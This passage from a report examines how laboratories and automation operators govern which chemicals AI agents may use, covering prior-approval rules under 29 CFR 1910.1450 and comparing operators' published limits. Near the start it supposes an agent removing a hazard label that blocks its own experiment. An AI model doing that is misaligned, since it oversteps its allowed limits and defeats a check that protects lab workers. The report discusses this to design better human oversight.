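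Emerald users who think a label is too strict can overrule it at any time. That is reasonable for a chemist who knows that a mixture is too dilute to burn. It would be riskier for an agent, which could remove a label blocking its own experiment. A laboratory could prevent this by letting agents add labels but having only people remove them. It is unclear whether Emerald does this.

### Rules for everyone on the site

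The clearest rules for admitting chemicals come from institutions where people do most of the work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, home of the A-Lab, requires institutional approval for chemicals on its restricted list, including those that other institutions bring in. The US Department of Energy may have to approve some substances before they come on site, according to the laboratory's *Hazardous Material Management* (2026). These rules apply to the substance regardless of who requests it, so they would cover a restricted chemical ordered by an agent.

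SLAC, another national laboratory, sorts hazardous chemicals into categories and bans one category entirely. If a chemical belongs to more than one, SLAC's *Chemical Screening Requirements* (2021) applies the most restrictive. Software could easily enforce such a rule for single substances, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's findings on industrial accidents suggest that lists will miss many dangerous combinations of chemicals.

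Vanderbilt University's *Chemical Safety Protocol* (2023) requires the principal investigator or a designated safety person to approve the use of any flammable chemical in advance. It defines a flammable solvent as one with a flash point (the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite in air) below 37.8 °C, so the rule covers many everyday solvents, including ethanol and acetone.

A rule this broad catches more proposals but requires more approvals. If an agent wants to try eight solvents and six are flammable, the investigator could approve the six separately or all at once for the whole campaign. Separate approvals can lead to fatigue, while a single approval may cover combinations with oxidants that nobody considered.

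Bakar Labs' *Hazardous Materials and Equipment* prohibits materials such as explosives because the shared laboratory generally lacks the infrastructure to work with them. The ban protects people, but it also depends on the laboratory's facilities, so a better-equipped laboratory could safely allow some of the same materials.

### The legal duty to define prior approval

The US laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, already requires employers that use hazardous chemicals in laboratories to have a written chemical hygiene plan. The plan must specify when "a particular laboratory operation, procedure or activity" needs approval from the employer or the employer's designee before it begins (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018 edition).

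The standard does not list the operations that need prior approval. According to Lab Manager, the employer decides which work is hazardous enough to need it, such as work with a potentially explosive chemical. An agent's new reagent, such as the eleventh oxidant in the earlier Chan–Lam campaign, therefore needs prior approval only if the laboratory has written a rule that covers it.

| What the plan says needs approval | Does the new oxidant need approval? |
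|---|---|
| Any flammable chemical | Only if it is flammable |
| Any chemical on a restricted list | Only if the list includes it |
| Any potentially explosive mixture | Only if somebody recognises the danger |
| Any reagent outside the campaign's approved list | Yes |

The first three rules could all allow a strong oxidant that might react violently with a solvent already on the list. The fourth catches every new reagent but not a new combination of approved ones, such as DMSO with a strong oxidant. A laboratory could cover both cases by requiring approval for any reagent, combination, temperature or volume outside the approved scope. Carnegie Mellon University's *Chemical Hygiene Plan* (2021), for its Qatar campus, has separate headings for evaluating new procedures and for unattended operations, which both matter when robots carry out an agent's plans overnight.

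The wording does not settle whether adding a reagent makes a new "procedure". A chemist might see the eleventh oxidant as a minor change to an approved Chan–Lam reaction, while a safety officer might see a new operation. The two can discuss it when a person is running the reaction, but an automated system needs a rule that software can apply.

The standard also leaves "designee" undefined. It requires the chemical hygiene officer, who gives technical guidance on the plan, to be a qualified employee, and it defines an employee as an individual, so software can't hold that role. But it doesn't expressly require whoever grants prior approval to be an employee. A laboratory that wants a human to make that decision should say so in its plan.

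### Other ways the standard could apply to an agent

If a laboratory produces a by-product whose composition it does not know, the employer must assume that the by-product is hazardous and apply the chemical hygiene plan. This could happen often in an open search, where the instruments may not identify everything that a reaction leaves behind. The duty does not require approval for every well.

Employers must also inform workers about hazards before assigning them to "new exposure situations". If an agent adds a toxic reagent on Tuesday night, the person who prepares its stock solution on Wednesday may need new information first. The standard requires a review of the plan at least once a year, but an annual review would come too late for that person. An agent that added ten chemicals each working day would add about 2,500 between annual reviews.

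There is an exception for laboratory uses with no potential for employee exposure, such as a test strip that already contains its chemicals. An enclosed robot may not qualify, because people can be exposed to its chemicals when they fill its bottles, open its plates or empty its waste.

The standard has gaps where an agent's mistakes could matter most. It defines hazardous chemicals mainly by their health effects, and the plan has to protect workers from health hazards. It defines physical hazards, such as explosives and oxidisers, separately. Many oxidisers also count as health hazards because they damage skin or eyes, but an employer could meet the main requirements while paying little attention to runaway reactions between mild chemicals. Other workplace laws may cover that danger.

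An appendix to the standard gives broader advice that employers do not have to follow. It recommends additional review before scaling up a reaction, treating substances of unknown toxicity as toxic, and updating the safety programme whenever a laboratory introduces new processes, chemicals or equipment. Following the last recommendation would alert people to an agent's new reagent even if the plan's approval rules did not.

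The standard covers laboratory work in containers that one person can easily and safely handle. It excludes production and anything that simulates production, so a project that begins in microplate wells may fall under different rules once it reaches a pilot plant.

### Comparing the operators

The table uses the four degrees of freedom where they fit. They don't fit general safety policies, which restrict chemicals without giving an agent any particular degree of freedom. The last column lists unclear points, on which an operator may have private rules or rules published elsewhere.

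| Operator | Degree of freedom allowed | Who approves | Scale | What is undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, TEMPO project | Degree 3, within a known reaction class | Chemists choose proposals and review plans | Microlitres, then bench tests | What "control" of the equipment includes |
| Molecule.one, 2025 data campaign | Degree 2: many substrates, few sets of conditions | Unclear | 10–100 microlitres; 12,000 reactions a week | Forbidden chemicals; limits on stock solutions |
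| Google, MXene project | At least degree 3: a new route to a known type of material | People led the work | One semi-automated reactor | Limits on gases, temperature and quantity |
| Emerald Cloud Lab | Users can create records for new molecules | Software tests records; users can overrule hazard labels | Unclear | Who admits the physical chemical; what agents may do |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | No degree set; restricted chemicals need approval | The institution, sometimes the Department of Energy | Whole site | Any separate process for agents |
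| Vanderbilt University | No degree set; flammables need approval | Principal investigator or safety person | Any use | Whether one approval can cover a campaign |
| Anthropic, MHS (a standard, not a laboratory) | Device settings within stated limits | Users or manufacturers describe the limits | Each device | Whether limits can cover mixtures |

The entries for OpenAI and Google mostly describe what happened in one project. Those for Berkeley and Vanderbilt describe policies, which are weak evidence of what people actually do. In Toronto, for example, a researcher bypassed the approval step by editing an agent's campaign record, which nobody could have learned from the rules alone. Published projects may not show typical practice either, because chemists may review plans less carefully in routine work.

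The lack of a published rule is also weak evidence that no rule exists. In an invented example, five of ten laboratories have a written limit on new reagents, but only one of the five publishes it. Four of the nine laboratories that publish nothing still have a limit, so learning that a laboratory has published none lowers the chance that it has one only from 50% to 44%. Companies do have reasons to keep such rules private, including trade secrets and the worry that a list of dangerous chemicals could help someone misuse them.

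### Safety, equipment or cost?

Laboratories set their published limits for different reasons. Berkeley restricts chemicals because of their risks, the A-Lab used air-stable ingredients because its robots worked in open air, and Molecule.one chose small volumes because they were cheaper. Any of these reasons can lead to a fixed list of options, and the list alone doesn't show which one applied. A list might leave out an air-sensitive reagent because it catches fire in air or only because it stops working.

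A laboratory's reason for keeping reactions small matters when circumstances change. Suppose a new robot makes 1-millilitre reactions as cheap as 100-microlitre ones. A laboratory that kept reactions small to save money would have no reason to continue, while one that did so for safety would want heat measurements before it changed anything. In the earlier example of a reaction that runs away at 10 millilitres, the mixture would warm by 9 degrees at 1 millilitre, compared with 2.7 at 100 microlitres.

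Equipment limits can disappear in the same way. If the A-Lab gained a sealed, air-free enclosure, it could handle many new ingredients, and an agent might treat all of them as available. The enclosure would remove the hazard of contact with air but would not make the ingredients safe to mix with each other.

A limit can also be stricter than safety requires. Molecule.one's few sets of conditions excluded many harmless solvents because the company wanted a high success rate. An agent would need a good scientific reason to request one of these solvents, but the safety review could be short.

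Operators could record the reason for each limit and what would justify changing it. The next person could then see from "100 microlitres, to save material" that nobody has reviewed the safety of a larger volume, or from "100 microlitres, until someone has measured the heat" that they need to measure the heat first.
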